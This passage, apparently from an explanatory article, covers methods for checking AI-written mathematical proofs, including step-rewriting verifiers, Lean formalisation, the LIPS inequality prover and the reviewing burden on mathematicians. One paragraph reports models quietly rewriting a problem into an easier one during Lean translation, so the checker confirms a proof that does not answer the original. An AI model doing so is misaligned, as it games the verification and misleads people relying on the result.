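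The method also found more errors than direct judging in research-level proofs. In a single run with GPT-5.5 on 16 solutions from the June round of First Proof, it found 66% of the 24 known errors and direct judging found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of the errors that either method reported matched one the referees had identified. Before checking a proof, both methods compared the statement it proves with the original problem, which helps catch solutions that answer an easier question.

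Errors in whole research papers were harder to find. In 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs, with or without the rewriting. It also reported several errors per paper that the authors had not mentioned. Some of these may be real, so the share of false reports is unknown.

The rewriting can introduce mistakes. The model might put a proper AM-GM proof of the bound into the block above, and the verifier would then accept an argument that the writer never gave. To prevent this, the system can compare the blocks with the original proof and correct any differences. Results were worse without this comparison, though still better than with direct judging.

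OSVerify's validation step can also check errors proposed by the block method. On Hard2Verify solutions, with gpt-oss-120b and at most 5% false alarms, this combination rejected 94.4% of the invalid solutions, compared with 89.6% for the block method with voting.

### Proofs that a program checks

A formal proof language such as Lean removes the need for a language model to judge each step. The writer states the theorem in code, like this version of the bound for xyz:

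```
theorem xyz_bound (x y z : ℝ)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z)
    (h : x + y + z = 6) : x * y * z ≤ 8
```

The writer then supplies a proof, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules. Lean rejects a proof that generalizes from three test cases, applies a theorem without establishing its conditions, omits a case, or relies on a rounded decimal. However, the writer can leave a gap by typing `sorry` or can add new axioms, so a reader should check for both. If the proof contains neither, the reader can trust the theorem as stated without following the argument.

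An error can still enter when someone translates the problem into code. If the last condition above were x + y + z = −6, no positive numbers would satisfy it, so Lean would accept a proof that xyz ≤ 1 or any other conclusion about such numbers. Lean's conventions can also surprise a mathematician. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, so one can prove that a − b ≥ 0 for all natural numbers a and b. The translation may also leave out part of the problem, such as the half of `IsGreatest` that requires the maximum to be attained.

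A model may also make the problem easier when translating it into Lean. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes models that rewrite a problem into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent, and sometimes they are not. Lean will correctly confirm the proof of the new problem even when that proof does not solve the original.

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much can depend on the translation. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said it had used Lean to formalise 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this takes far less work than reading the proofs, but it requires someone who knows the field, and a statement in research mathematics can rest on many pages of definitions.

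Signal Desk reports that the three papers OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, but it would not detect a wrong sign in the theorem statement. A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the accompanying prose proof is valid, since whoever wrote the code may have repaired an invalid step.

A prose proof may be correct even if attempts to find a Lean proof fail. Formalising research can take experts months or years, even with help from AI, because Lean's libraries lack many of the necessary definitions, according to *Pseudo-Formalization*. OpenAI's 300 results suggest that formalising is becoming easier, at least in fields that the libraries cover well. But readers still depend on people or language models to check proofs that nobody has managed to formalise.

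### Symbolic tools for inequalities

For olympiad inequalities, programs can do much of the work that language models do badly. *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called LIPS. In LIPS, a program applies known inequalities such as AM-GM, and it can try every way to fit a given inequality to an expression because there are only finitely many. A language model suggests how to rewrite expressions, which can be done in infinitely many ways. Lean checks the finished proof, so a bad suggestion can waste time but cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

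One of their examples is to show that, for positive a, b, c with a² + b² + c² = 1,

1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2) ≤ 1/(6ab+c²) + 1/(6bc+a²) + 1/(6ca+b²).

The program finds 162 ways to apply the inequality u² + v² ≥ 2uv here, but only six of them leave an inequality that is still true. One of the others takes u = a and v = √2, which correctly gives a² + 2 ≥ 2√2·a. The program could then replace 1/(a²+2) with the larger fraction 1/(2√2·a) and treat the other two terms the same way. But this makes the left side too large. At a = b = c = 1/√3, it is about 1.84, while the right side is about 1.29.

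The choice u = a, v = b works. It gives 6ab ≤ 3a² + 3b², so 1/(6ab+c²) is at least 1/(3a²+3b²+c²), which equals 1/(3−2c²) because the squares add up to 1. With the same bound for the other two terms, it remains to show that

1/(a²+2) + 1/(b²+2) + 1/(c²+2) ≤ 1/(3−2a²) + 1/(3−2b²) + 1/(3−2c²).

The rest of the proof is short:

> Let t be a², b² or c². Then 1/(3−2t) − 1/(t+2) = (3t−1)/D, where D = (3−2t)(t+2) = 6 − t − 2t². For t between 0 and 1, D is positive and decreasing, and it equals 49/9 at t = 1/3. So (3t−1)/D ≥ (9/49)(3t−1), whether t is above or below 1/3. The sum over a², b² and c² is therefore at least (9/49)(3 − 3) = 0.

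To discard the other 156 options, LIPS looks for counterexamples in two ways. The first is algebraic and divides the possible values of the variables into finitely many regions. No polynomial in the problem changes sign within a region, so checking one point is enough to decide whether the inequality holds there. In principle this method can also prove an inequality, but the computation grows extremely fast with the number of variables, and the result is not a proof that a person can follow. The second method is numerical. To test whether f ≤ g, LIPS searches for values of the variables that make g − f as small as possible, and any values that make it negative are a counterexample.

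LIPS proved 56 of 61 olympiad inequalities within 90 minutes each. The best earlier method proved 41 and produced no readable proofs. LIPS handles only algebraic inequalities, so it could not have helped with the tiling or labyrinth problems.

Searching for counterexamples is also useful by itself for checking a model's solution. It would quickly refute the claim that xyz ≤ 4 by finding 2, 2, 2. But testing a true final statement, such as the inequality about three fractions that DeepSeek-R1 tried to prove, reveals nothing about the proof. Testing the intermediate claims can help, since the reversed bound in that argument fails for unequal values such as 8, 1 and 1/8. Even this won't expose the flaw in the solution with three triples, because every line in it is true.

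### The work left for human readers

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that catching errors is only part of the problem. He sees understanding as the purpose of academic mathematics, and thinks answers matter mainly for the insight they bring. To gain that insight, other mathematicians have to work through a proof and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which takes a lot of effort even when the author explains everything well.

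Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Their proofs are often full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, which Cohn calls "math slop". Such a proof may be correct and contain new ideas, but reading it carefully can be very slow and unpleasant. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing someone else's discovery than for making one, though Cohn expects this to change. *One-Sided Verification* cites Cohn's post as a warning that people who publish AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift the checking onto other researchers.

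DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object more strongly. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it and use its ideas. They now describe OpenAI's October release as "industrial pollution" and argue that large numbers of unexamined manuscripts will exhaust the limited attention this process depends on.

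It is too harsh to call papers like the eleven preprints "noise", because their main results held up in an expert review. But the preprints also support the point about attention, since specialists had to confirm the mistakes before anyone could rely on the corrected versions.

Better filters can reduce only some of this work, because someone still has to read each valid proof. In the example with 10 valid candidates out of 100, a perfect verifier would reduce the number of reviews per valid proof from 6.4 to 1, the minimum possible. The formula for this number doesn't account for reading time, and a proof of the kind Cohn describes could still take weeks to read.
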